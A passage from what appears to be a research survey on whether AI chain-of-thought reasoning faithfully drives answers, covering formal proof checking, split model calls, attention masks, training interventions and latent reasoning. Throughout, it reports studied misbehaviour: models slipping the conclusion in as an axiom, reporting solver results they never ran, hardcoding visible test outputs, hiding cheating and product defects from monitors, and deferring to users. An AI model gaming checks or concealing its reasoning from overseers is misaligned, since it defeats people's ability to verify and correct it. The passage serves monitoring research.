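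Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, rebuilt the archive from source and traced everything the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. The search reached 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items, including the empty condition. The proof passes along a certificate for that condition, but Schiller found no step that uses the certificate's contents, though the method could miss some indirect uses. In any case, the objection is logically wrong, because a proof can establish that 2 = 2 along the way, never use it, and still be valid.

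The kernel guarantees that a proof is sufficient for its theorem, but not that every part of the proof is necessary. A person reading the files could take the geometric condition for a key idea even though the proof doesn't need it. The archive also shows that reasoning can be open to line-by-line inspection and still be far too long for anyone to follow.

Schiller separates three questions: whether the theorem follows in Lean's formal system, whether the checking software is sound, and whether the formal statement expresses what people meant. The kernel checks only whether the theorem follows. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) says that "the kernel only checks proofs, not statements", and *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) notes that a verified proof of a flawed formal statement is mathematically meaningless.

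The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to settle because it takes a few lines and comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. In high-risk cases, Lean's reference recommends a tool called comparator. A person first writes the statement in a trusted environment, and the tool then replays the proof through the kernel and checks that it proves exactly that statement. The model no longer writes the statement, but a person has to write it correctly. For most questions nobody has written one, so the model writes it itself.

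### How often the translation is wrong

A translation into code can fail to run, or it can run but encode the wrong meaning, and *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) recommends measuring the two failures separately. The first produces an error message, but the second produces a verdict that looks normal, and a tiny slip can cause it. In an example from *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026), a model writes "like" in one premise and "likes" in another, and a logic solver treats them as unrelated relations.

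A solver can return the right answer even when the model has mistranslated a premise. *LOGICPO* (2025) discusses the premise that James either takes the database course or has a part-time job, which in English suggests that he doesn't do both. The model translated it with a logical "or" that allows both, and the solver still returned the expected label. Judging translations by the final answers therefore underestimates how often they are wrong.

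*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured directly whether translations into Lean keep the meaning of their sources. Eight systems translated 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks, without proofs. When Lean accepted a translation as well formed, two language models graded whether it matched its source, and people reviewed samples of the grading. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could test its drafts in Lean and repair them, produced well-formed Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but translations that the graders accepted for only 57.7%. Human reviewers checked all 67 rejected translations and confirmed 54 real errors, covering 23.8% of the 227 statements.

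These errors can be hard to spot, and one of the three reviewers gave ten out of ten to a translation that contains one. The original statement is that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation follows this almost word for word, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as the zero matrix. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but lacks the identity, so the translated statement is false.

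Feedback from Lean raised the agent's share of well-formed translations by 49.3 percentage points on average, but the graders rejected nearly half of that gain as incorrect. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) also found that when models worked in a loop with the checker, more code compiled but no more of it matched the intended meaning. Lean's error messages help a model write code that compiles, but Lean has no access to the textbook, so it can't check whether the code matches the text.

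Newer models do far better. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with no tools and one attempt each, and they produced well-formed Lean for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements. GPT-5.2, the only grader, rejected 54 of these translations. Two other models, one of them Opus 5.5 itself, reviewed the rejections, classed just 4 as translation errors and attributed most of the rest to mistakes by the grader. Nobody checked the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 may have seen the statements in training, since the textbooks are public. Even so, the GPT-5.2 agent's rate of nearly one error in four is clearly out of date for textbook mathematics.

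A translator has less to work from in everyday reasoning, because no library defines the terms. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 would distort a translation to make a proof succeed. The models had to invent their own formal vocabulary and axioms for 303 logic problems written in English. When a model produced the translation and proof in one pass, the paper found no systematic sign of such distortion, and the models usually reported failure instead.

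They then split the work into two stages. The first stage wrote the axioms and the theorem. The second received these along with the English original, and had to write the proof without changing the axioms or the theorem. GPT-5 added axioms during the proving stage in 107 of 909 runs. Of the 105 additions the researchers classified, 59 were the conclusion itself, added as an assumption. DeepSeek-R1 almost never did this, and its errors came in translating the English. On one problem, it wrote in its reasoning that a certain reading of a premise would make the theorem trivial, then chose that reading, and the proof passed.

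Ordinary software can catch GPT-5's additions by comparing the axioms in the translation with those in the final file. It could also have prevented them by copying the translation into that file instead of letting the model write it out again. DeepSeek-R1's misreadings produce the same axioms in both stages, so only someone who checks the axioms against the English will find the errors.

The guarantee is also lost if the model reports a result without running the code. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that models sometimes did this, presenting verdicts in the solver's vocabulary, and that the code returned a different verdict when someone did run it. The program surrounding the model has to run the code and pass on the result, because otherwise the answer is ordinary generated text.

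### Dividing an argument among model calls

Many questions are hard to translate into code. The reasoning can instead stay in English and be split among several language model calls, each of which receives only part of the material. In *Selection-Inference*, Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) alternated between a call that picks facts and a call that draws a conclusion from them. Later that year, in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) trained separate networks for these jobs and further restricted what each could read.

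1. The selection network reads the question and a numbered list of facts. It outputs only labels, such as "sent 3", and a program copies out the sentences they refer to.
2. The inference network receives the copied sentences without the question and writes a statement that follows from them. The program adds this statement to the facts.
3. A network called the halter reads the question and the new statement and decides whether they are enough for an answer. If not, the process returns to selection. If so, the halter runs again on the statement and the answer options, without the question, and picks the option that matches best.

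One question is what would reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The selection step picks the facts that a runway is a pathway for airplanes and that airports have runways. From these, the inference step derives that an airport runway is a pathway for airplanes. The selection step then adds the fact that congestion usually decreases as the number of pathways increases, and the inference step derives that more runways mean less congestion. The halter matches this to the option "increasing the number of runways at the airport".

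The design follows the textbook definition of a valid argument. Creswell and Shanahan call a chain of steps connected if every selected statement is either a given fact or an earlier conclusion, and valid if each conclusion also follows logically from the statements selected for it. The network that selects statements can only output labels of existing sentences, so it cannot invent one, and the chain is always connected. The chain may still be invalid, because a trained network draws each conclusion. That network doesn't see the question, however, so it cannot tailor its conclusions to the answer.

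Creswell and Shanahan trained each network separately on example steps and never rewarded the system for its final answers, so training did not encourage the networks to develop a private code between them. Viteri and colleagues had to use a penalty to discourage such a code.

The tests used a model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. On school science questions, the divided system scored 83.2% when it received only relevant facts and 72.9% when the list included distractors. A single network that wrote out its proof, with the same halter and search method added, scored 82.9% and 76.2%. Dividing the work therefore made little difference to accuracy, but it greatly reduced how often the proofs contained made-up facts. The single network made up facts on 18% of the problems without distractors and 40% of those with them, compared with 1% and 0% for the divided system.

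Another test replaced the facts with those from an unrelated question. A network that wrote a proof and then an answer still got 30.0% of the questions right, presumably from memory or by guessing, compared with 9.4% for the divided system without search. On a set of logic puzzles, the divided system's accuracy fell from 98.3% with one step to 38.4% with five, and searching among alternative chains raised the five-step accuracy only to 63.4%.

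### Breaking a question into smaller ones

Creswell and Shanahan's system needs a list of facts to select from. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method without that requirement, called factored decomposition. A model first breaks the question into smaller ones. A new call answers each smaller question without seeing the original, and the model may write more questions after reading the answers. A final call receives the original question with all the smaller questions and their answers, and chooses an option.

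They compared this with ordinary reasoning text and with a halfway version in which the model wrote and answered the smaller questions in one continuous text. They tested all three with an early Claude model on 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

| Measure | Ordinary reasoning text | Smaller questions, one text | Smaller questions, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
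| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The middle column helps to separate the effect of writing smaller questions from the effect of answering them in separate calls. Smaller questions alone made answers depend much more on the text, as the planted mistakes show, and separate calls added only a little. Resistance to the user's suggestion came from the separate calls, since smaller questions alone made the model more suggestible than ordinary reasoning did. This makes sense because a call that receives only "When was the band Paramore formed?" doesn't include the suggestion.

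The separate calls were 4.2 points less accurate than ordinary reasoning and only 2.1 points more accurate than answering from examples without reasoning. Sometimes the model wrote a smaller question that made no sense on its own, got no useful reply, and repeated the question. The last call also still receives the original question, so it can answer directly from that. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that this call can ignore smaller answers that don't fit its bias. Their method therefore makes reasoning more faithful but doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

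### Hourglass Reasoning

*Think Through a Bottleneck* (Zhu, July 2026) applies separation to a harder kind of problem, finding a rule from a few examples. Its system, Hourglass Reasoning, divides the work among model calls that each start with no memory of the others. The first call reads the examples and writes a scheme for describing them, along with working notes. The second uses both to write the rule, and the program then discards the notes. The third turns the scheme and rule into code. If the code fails on the examples, a repair call revises the scheme, rule and code.

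On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about transforming coloured grids, GPT-5.5 solved 60.6% in a single run with Hourglass, compared with 51.9% with the ordinary method of revising its code within one context. Asking for the same scheme and rule inside one context lowered the score to 41.5%, so the gain did not come from writing the rule down. Hourglass used an average of 61,911 tokens per run, compared with 19,594 for the ordinary method, and Zhu did not test the ordinary method with the same number of tokens. Making the rule explicit can also lose information. On puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, where the system had to work from written rules without code, GPT-5.5 scored 46.5% with Hourglass and 58.3% when it answered directly.

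The hourglass design restricts information less than its name suggests, because every call also receives the original examples. The call that writes the code could work out its own rule from them and ignore the written one. When Zhu withheld the scheme and rule from the repair call, GPT-5.5's score fell only from 60.6% to 58.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 62.4% to 72.8%. Zhu suggests that the code may already carry the structure of the rule, but the result fits equally well with a repair call that works mainly from the code and the examples. Zhu acknowledges that the separation depends on prompts and fresh contexts, and that "the bottleneck carries no formal guarantee".

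A stricter version, which would be easy to specify, would give the examples to the calls that find the rule but not to the call that writes the code. The software could enforce this on every run. It would probably reduce accuracy, because the coding call could no longer use the examples to fill gaps in a vague rule.

### What stays inside each call

Where the software does restrict what each call receives, it splits the opaque computation into pieces that people can examine separately. A tester can run an inference network on the same two sentences a hundred times, or replace it with a program and see whether the answer changes. One question from Radhakrishnan and colleagues is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. Separate calls return 1996 and 2004, and a program could compare them. The remaining opaque steps would be the model's choice of what to ask and its recall of the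 two dates, which anyone can look up.

That choice is the hardest part to divide further. Some call has to read the whole question to split it up, and it may settle on an answer while doing so. Suppose a firm uses such a system to decide whether to hire someone, and the splitting call's weights favour rejection. It could ask only about gaps in the applicant's career and missed deadlines. Even if each reply were true, each call ran in isolation, and a program added up the results, the splitting call would have decided the outcome. Creswell and Shanahan's selection network has similar freedom, since it sees the question when it chooses among true sentences. The text shows which sentences it chose but not why.

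People can take this choice away from the model by fixing the list of questions in advance, so that every applicant faces the same ones. This works for decisions that recur in the same form. Whoever writes the list then has to do the translation, and each reply still comes from a complete network whose output may depend on factors not stated in the reply.

The opaque part therefore shrinks more for some tasks than for others. In the car park example, only the model's reading of one sentence remains opaque, and a person can check that reading against three lines of code. In the job applicant example, most of the task is deciding what matters, and that decision is about as opaque when the rest is divided among isolated calls as it was in a single call.

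## The case for blocking or training away the shortcut inside one model

Deleting the question or splitting the work among programs and separate calls replaces an ordinary model with a more restricted system, which can lower accuracy. A middle option is to keep one model that reads the question, writes its reasoning and answers in a single run, but to block part of what it can read while it answers or train it to rely on its written reasoning.

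These methods are attractive partly because developers can apply them to models they already have. Wang and colleagues also give a reason to prefer them in training. A question usually has one correct answer but many good arguments for it, so if a developer forces the written reasoning alone to determine the answer from the start, the model may produce reasoning that merely reveals the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore start with the ordinary arrangement, in which the question helps the model interpret its own reasoning, and then weaken the shortcut.

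### Four training sets

Their method, CASE, starts with fine-tuning on four sets of examples. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes the reasoning.

| Training set | Question | Reasoning | Answer to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | original | correct | correct |
| Counterfactual reasoning | original | argues for a wrong answer | that wrong answer |
| Biased question | original, plus a claim that an MIT professor believes a wrong answer | correct | correct |
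| Empty question | removed | correct | correct |

The first two sets together penalise a model that ignores the text. The loss on an answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. A model that ignores the text must split its probability between two answers to the same question, so its average loss cannot fall below ln 2, or about 0.69, while a model that follows the text can bring the loss close to zero. The biased questions train the model to keep its answer when only the question changes, and the empty ones train it to answer from the text.

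The model learns to write reasoning only from the standard set. On the other three sets, the loss covers only the answer, because otherwise the model would learn to argue for wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues connect these losses to information theory. For the empty-question set, for example, they prove that

I(R;A) ≥ H(A) + average of ln p(a | r),

so a lower loss raises a lower bound on the information that the text carries about the answer. The texts and answers in this inequality come from the training data, however, and training cannot change how much information those texts carry. It can only make the model better at using them. That is worth having, but the inequality doesn't show that the model's own reasoning becomes more informative.

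### A mask at answer time

After fine-tuning, the model can still attend to the question while it answers, so CASE adds a mask. Once the answer begins, the software blocks answer tokens from attending to question tokens by setting those attention scores to minus infinity in every layer. The model can read the question as usual while it writes its reasoning.

The mask has two exceptions. On multiple-choice tasks, the answer options stay visible because the model has to match its conclusion to one of them. On true-or-false tasks, a fifth of the question's tokens stay visible to help the model tell which statement it is judging.

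For the tokens that the mask does cover, Wang and colleagues prove a structural result. If h stands for the hidden states at the reasoning tokens, then

p(a | q, h) = p(a | h).

This condition resembles the one for faithfulness by construction, but with h in place of the text r. The model had access to the question when it computed h, so h can differ between two questions even when the reasoning text is identical.

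```
Mask the question:
question + words of the reasoning ──> hidden states ──> answer

Delete the question and run the model again:
question ──> words of the reasoning ──> new hidden states ──> answer
```

The silent machine, which writes "I considered the options carefully" whatever the hint is, could still use the hint despite the mask. While processing "carefully", it could copy the hint from the question into that word's hidden state, then use it from there to produce the answer. Deletion would prevent this, because the second run would compute the hidden state from the five words alone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the mask doesn't remove question information already stored in the hidden states.

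### How much of the improvement is automatic

Wang and colleagues tested CASE on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and four sets of questions. They used four measures of faithfulness, each between 0 and 1:

- **Filler:** replace the reasoning with dots and count how many answers change.
- **Early answering:** cut the reasoning off after each sentence. The score is higher if the model reaches its final answer only late in the text.
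- **Planted reasoning:** substitute an argument for a different answer and count how many answers change.
- **Direct effect:** keep the reasoning, substitute a question with a different answer, and count how many answers change. Here a low score is good.

The overall score is the fourth root of filler × early answering × planted reasoning × (1 − direct effect). These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions:

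| Version | Accuracy | Filler | Early answering | Planted reasoning | Direct effect | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.962 | 0.358 | 0.165 |
| Training only | 94.6% | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.994 | 0.230 | 0.217 |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.968 | 0.018 | 0.627 |
| Both | 94.4% | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.976 | 0.002 | 0.646 |

CASE had the highest overall score in all 12 combinations of model and question set, on average 37% above the best competing method. Its accuracy averaged 74.9%, level with the most accurate alternative in each combination. This is the best evidence for the middle position because it suggests that a developer can block direct access to most of the question without losing accuracy.

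The faithfulness scores need more caution. The original model changed 96% of its answers when the text argued for something else, but only 4% when dots replaced the text. It evidently follows an argument when given one but can answer without one. With the mask on, a model that receives dots can see neither its reasoning nor the question, so most of its answers would probably change however it normally reaches them. The rise in the filler and early-answering scores is therefore close to automatic. These two scores also account for most of the overall gain. If the mask had changed nothing else, the overall score would still have risen from 0.165 to 0.56.

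Results on StrategyQA, where each question has only two possible answers, show another problem with the filler test. Blind guessing would change about half of the answers, but with CASE the dots changed 93% of Llama's answers and 99.8% of Qwen3 8B's. Many of the replies were probably neither "true" nor "false" and counted as changes because they didn't match the original answer. If so, the test counted invalid replies as evidence that the model relied on its reasoning.

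On the same questions, the direct effect got worse in two of the three models, rising from 0.382 to 0.480 on Llama and from 0.198 to 0.366 on Qwen. In all three models, training alone lowered the direct effect and adding the mask raised it again. When Wang and colleagues masked different shares of the question on Llama, the direct effect was 0.226 with no mask and 0.650 with the whole question masked.

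They attribute this to the model losing track of which statement it has to judge. Suppose the text says that Aristotle died long before anyone built a laptop. That makes "Aristotle used a laptop" false and "Aristotle lived before laptops" true, so a model that can't see the statement has to guess. But guessing alone would change only about half of the answers. The other changes may come from invalid replies, or from information about the new question that reaches the answer through the hidden states.

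The deletion result is harder to explain, because deletion gives a stronger guarantee than masking but scored worse. Using the same trained Llama model on ARC-Easy, Wang and colleagues deleted the question before the model answered instead of masking it. Accuracy was 93.8%, slightly below the 94.4% with the mask, and the overall score was only 0.374. The direct effect was 0.202, even though the options were the only part of the question that could reach the answer. Wang and colleagues point out that deletion also discards the hidden states formed with the question in view. This could lower accuracy, but it can't make a deleted question influence the answer. The direct effect seems more likely to come from random sampling of answers or from altered options.

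The mask needs no training data, which helps explain how well CASE transfers. After training on StrategyQA, Llama scored 0.614 overall on ARC-Easy, about the same as with the mask alone.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also raises doubts about blocking attention to the question at all. In it, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju studied models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Reasoning that was more useful to a monitor tended to come with more attention from the answer to the question, and often with less attention from the answer to the reasoning. This is only a correlation, and reasoning can be useful to a monitor without causing the answer. But the finding suggests that attention to the question is not always a sign of a shortcut.

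### Changing only the training update

Jia and colleagues leave the question visible when the model answers and intervene only during training. They use GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that Viteri and colleagues adapted for their bottleneck. The model's responses and their scores stay the same, and only the update to the weights changes. They tried four versions:

1. The *update mask* blocks attention from the answer to the question while the program recalculates the probabilities for the update.
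2. The *gradient mask* leaves that calculation alone but stops the error signal from passing through the same attention links, so the update cannot directly strengthen them.
3. *CoT gradient* lets only the computation at reasoning tokens contribute directly to changes in the weights.
4. *FACT* shifts the question's hidden states in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains the model to perform well despite the shift.

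None of these methods needs a second model to judge the reasoning. But a model trained to avoid shortcuts still runs in the usual way, with nothing blocking them, so training can make faithful reasoning more likely but can't guarantee it.

To see whether the tendency had changed, Jia and colleagues needed measures of sufficiency, completeness and necessity that didn't depend on the task. For sufficiency they had a separate model read the text and measured its uncertainty about the answer. For the other two they first compared answer probabilities with and without an attention mask:

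direct effect = D( p(a | q, r) ‖ p(a | r) )

necessity = D( p(a | q, r) ‖ p(a | q) )

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The term p(a | r) is computed with a mask, so the direct-effect measure misses information about the question stored in the reasoning's hidden states.

They checked the measures on two models, Qwen3 8B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using science questions on which an added hint had changed the model's answer. Four other models judged whether the hint's influence was stated in the reasoning. It was stated in 89.4% of cases for Qwen and 54.3% for DeepSeek, so the measures should have ranked Qwen as more faithful, but the necessity measure ranked DeepSeek higher.

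One possible reason is that a model can use text it doesn't need. Suppose a model writes "the professor suggests B, so I will go with B" and answers from that sentence. If the sentence is hidden, the model can still read the hint in the question and answer B. The answer barely changes, so the measure scores the reasoning as unnecessary.

Jia and colleagues therefore relied mainly on gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to each token. They used the question's share of the total to measure the direct effect and the reasoning's share to measure necessity. Each share ranked the two models correctly, but a measure unrelated to faithfulness would do so half the time. The two shares are also nearly one measurement, because a larger share for the reasoning usually leaves less for the question. And each share is a sum over tokens, so reasoning can get a larger share just by being longer.

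### Shortcuts that become visible

In the first experiment, Gemma 3 1B, a small model, learned arithmetic from problems that each came with a professor's guess. The guess was right 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% by copying it. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom mentioned them. All four changes to the update made the model mention the guess much more often. CoT gradient also gave clearly higher accuracy on problems with wrong guesses, so it seems to have reduced the copying as well as exposing it.

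Mentioning the guess in the reasoning doesn't prove that the answer came through the text. Jia and colleagues therefore changed the guess in either the question or the reasoning and compared how much each change shifted the answer. This is close to the test that separates the relay machine from the parallel machine. The ordinary model responded increasingly to the question. With CoT gradient and the two masks, the model responded about equally to both or more to the reasoning, while FACT gave less consistent results.

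In the second experiment, Gemma 3 4B was trained to repair faulty programs. It received a program and some visible tests, and earned its reward by passing those tests. It could pass them without fixing the program by writing a table of the expected output for each visible input. Every version of the training led to such tables. The pass rate approached 100% on visible tests but levelled off at about 32% on hidden tests.

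The difference was in the reasoning. After ordinary training or the gradient mask, the model reasoned about bugs and edge cases and almost never wrote out the table there. With CoT gradient, the update mask or FACT, it often wrote the table in its reasoning before repeating it in the answer. The results were similar with a 12-billion-weight model. A monitor could have caught these cheats by reading the reasoning, though reading the submitted program would work just as well when the table also appears there.

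The third experiment is more informative about behaviour outside training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints only at test time. They compared only ordinary training and CoT gradient, because the computing resources needed for the two masks grow with the square of the text's length. The two resulting models were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. As ordinary training went on, the model's reasoning mentioned a smaller and smaller share of the hints it followed. With CoT gradient, the reasoning mentioned about 90% of them.

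In two of the three settings, the shortcut persisted but became easier to see. Jia and colleagues say their methods improve faithfulness and auditability but not necessarily robustness. This visibility is still a large gain for someone who wants to catch a model following a bad hint, but it is less useful to someone who needs the hint to have no effect.

### Rewarding dependence on the text

Other methods change what the model is rewarded for. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West, Bosselut and Faltings, 2024) describes an early example, FRODO. One model writes the reasoning and another answers, and both learn from comparisons between better and worse examples. The training encourages the second model to follow the reasoning, but that model still receives the question.

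In Wang and colleagues' tests, the dependence that training produced on one kind of question did not hold on another. They trained FRODO on StrategyQA with a small DeepSeek model, and its direct effect on those questions was 0.032. On ARC-Easy, the trained system's direct effect was 0.624, compared with 0.426 for the original model, and its accuracy was 56.2%, compared with 85.6%.

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, rewarded sensitivity to errors directly. During training, a small editing network changes a step in the reasoning, for example by replacing a minus sign with a plus. A checking program confirms that the original reasoning was valid and the edited version r′ is not. The loss is then

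ordinary loss − λ · D( p(a | q, r) ‖ p(a | q, r′) ),

where λ sets how much the second term counts. The model does better if its answer probabilities move when the reasoning breaks. When the researchers changed a step to 20 + 8, a conventionally trained model still answered 12, while theirs answered 28.

On school word problems, the share of correct answers that changed after such an edit rose from 22.4% to 85.1%, while accuracy fell only from 81.3% to 80.5%. The edits have to vary, since the share reached only 71.3% with a fixed list of swaps, apparently because the model could learn superficial rules about particular symbols. On kinds of edits that never appeared in training, the share was between 64% and 76%. The method also needs a task in which a program can identify a broken step, and the gain was only 16.6 points on open questions that required looking up documents.

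Another weakness of the reward is that it counts any change in the answer, whether or not the change follows from the edit. A model could solve the problem from the question, check whether the text contains an error, and change its answer only if it finds one. It would score well on sensitivity while still using the shortcut for its ordinary answers. The example with 28 shows that the model can follow an edited step to its consequence, but the reward doesn't require this. Akter and colleagues prove theorems about preventing shortcuts, but these assume that the edited steps affect the answer, and the paper offers them as guidance, not as guarantees in practice.

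### Rewarding disclosure

A reward can also depend on what the reasoning reveals to a reader. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added a cue to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion. They then tested whether a second model could use the first model's reasoning to predict what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction failed, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and training favoured rewrites that made the prediction succeed.

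In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and says they think it wasn't. Before training, the model noted this opinion but gave other reasons for agreeing, and didn't say the opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it argued that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and gave the same answer as before.

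On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of cue-driven answers that a monitor could identify rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Across settings, a combined score for catches and false alarms rose by about 35 points. The improvement carried over to cues absent from training, but much less to cues against an option, where the combined score rose only from 53% to 57%. When the second question differed more generally, such as by asking for the least instead of the most, prediction improved by about 2 points. Hase and Potts found no transfer between training on cues and training on these general changes.

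This training doesn't require the reasoning to cause the answer. The parallel machine, which reports the hint but copies its answer from the prompt, would pass the prediction test. The donut model might be doing the same thing, deferring to the user through one mechanism and reporting it through another. A reliable report may be enough for a monitor. But the answer doesn't depend on the report, so later training could remove the report without changing the behaviour.

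Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, avoid choosing particular cues or a particular monitor. They reward reasoning for carrying information about the output that the question doesn't already give. The model writes n texts r₁ to rₙ for the same question, each followed by an output. The reward for text i is

[ ln p(aᵢ | q, rᵢ) − ln( average over k of p(aᵢ | q, rₖ) ) ] ÷ length of aᵢ.

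Suppose there are two texts, and an output has probability 0.9 after its own text and 0.1 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the bracket is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.59. If the output is equally probable after both texts, the bracket is zero.

The reward is also zero if the model always reasons and answers the same way. For a given hint, the relay machine always writes the same sentence and gives the same answer, so its reward is zero even though its text is perfectly faithful. The method can therefore train a model only on questions where the model's outputs vary.

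A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code linking texts to outputs. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by limiting how far the trained model's response to a given text can depart from the original model's, though they acknowledge that this is no guarantee. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, showed that information about the output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, since a monitor may fail to extract it.

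Some experiments with the method used models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less revealing. These included a programming model that had learned to cheat on tests and hide the cheating from a monitor, and a customer-service model that denied product defects.

| Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programming | programs that are correct | 11.2% | 48.6% |
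| Programming | cheats that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Customer service | defects that the model denies | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer service | denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The programming model improved even though the reward didn't check whether its programs worked. Anwar and colleagues combined reasoning from the model before or after training with answers from the other version, and found that most of the improvement came from the new reasoning. The old model already wrote correct code when it received that reasoning. Its answers depended on the reasoning even before training, and training mostly changed what reasoning it wrote.

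Evidence that the method makes the outcome depend more on the reasoning is mixed. In the programming and customer-service models, cutting the reasoning short affected the outcome more after training than before. On three sets of harmful requests, training did not increase this effect, but monitors became better at predicting from the reasoning whether the response would be safe. The reasoning also less often contained a plan to comply that the response then failed to carry out.

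The experiments also show how easily training can undo such gains. To prepare one test, Anwar and colleagues trained a large model for 200 steps with a reward for shorter reasoning, and its monitorability score on difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. The customer-service model had learned to hide its reasoning after training on documents that described a monitor and the threat of being shut down, though none of them contained an example of hidden reasoning. Developers who rely on a trained tendency would have to measure it again after each such change to the weights.

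## The case for treating the hidden computation as the reasoning

All of these methods try to make an answer depend on written words. Another view is that the reasoning is in the hidden states rather than the words. A transformer uses these states to compute its answer, and may or may not reuse the text it outputs. If reasoning is whatever produces the answer, then the sequence of hidden states is the reasoning, and a model that computes its answer entirely in them is faithful without writing anything.

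### Reasoning without words

Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, an early model of this kind, in 2024. An ordinary model converts its last hidden state into a word and reads that word back in. Coconut skips the word for a fixed number of steps and feeds the hidden state itself into the next position. After these latent steps, also called continuous thoughts, it returns to words and writes its answer. CODI, a later method, trains the model to match some of the hidden states of a model that reasons in words. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) notes that, in general, nothing directly trains a latent step in such models to have particular contents, because the loss covers only the visible output.

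Looped models add computation in a different place. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained a family of models called Ouro that send every token's vector through the same stack of layers four times before predicting the next token. If M is the whole stack and h⁽⁰⁾ is the input text as vectors, then

h⁽ᵏ⁾ = M(h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) for k = 1, 2, 3, 4,

and the prediction comes from h⁽⁴⁾. The extra passes add depth without adding weights. Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. Training also taught the model to predict the next token after every loop, so a researcher can stop it early and see its provisional answer.

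Zhu and colleagues call a thinking process faithful if it is procedurally correct and if changing an intermediate state changes the answer accordingly. They argue that Ouro's hidden states meet this standard because the model computes its answer from them, whatever text it may also write. They checked whether the provisional answer changed from loop to loop. But they did not test whether altering a hidden state changes the answer accordingly, and say that "we cannot manipulate the latent reasoning process".

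Zhu and colleagues asked the model whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs from Quora meant the same thing. Its answer after two loops matched its answer after three loops on 551 pairs, and its answer after four loops on only 361. Probes, simple classifiers trained on hidden states, could not reliably predict a loop's answer from the states at the end of the previous loop. For a Qwen model that reasons in words, a probe predicted the eventual answer almost perfectly, which they take as a sign that the model's written reasoning hardly mattered.

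The changing answers show that the later loops affect the answer, but not that the states in between contain steps of an argument. With two possible answers, random guessing would match about 500 times in 1,000, so 361 matches means that the fourth loop usually reversed the second loop's answer. The second loop may have favoured one answer regardless of the pair. An ordinary transformer would probably also pass this test, since a provisional answer read from its middle layers often differs from the final one.

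### Changing the latent steps

The latent steps of Coconut and CODI occupy separate positions, so a program can overwrite them. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced one of six steps with zeros and let the run continue. This changed at least 10% to 20% of answers to school word problems in several models, but mostly fewer than 10% of answers to common-sense questions. Stronger base models were less sensitive to the replacement.

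Li and colleagues also traced how a change at one step affected later ones. When a model reasoned in words, the effect passed mainly to the next step. In the latent models, the effect often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went straight from an early step to the final one. Latent steps therefore have an order, but decoding them one at a time probably wouldn't reveal a compressed version of a written argument.

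In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) removed all the latent steps at once. They trained versions of GPT-2, a small, old model, on word problems and a task that requires following links through a graph. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Graph task | Without latent steps | Word problems | Without latent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
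| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Coconut, altered training schedule | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| Learned pause tokens, no feedback | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

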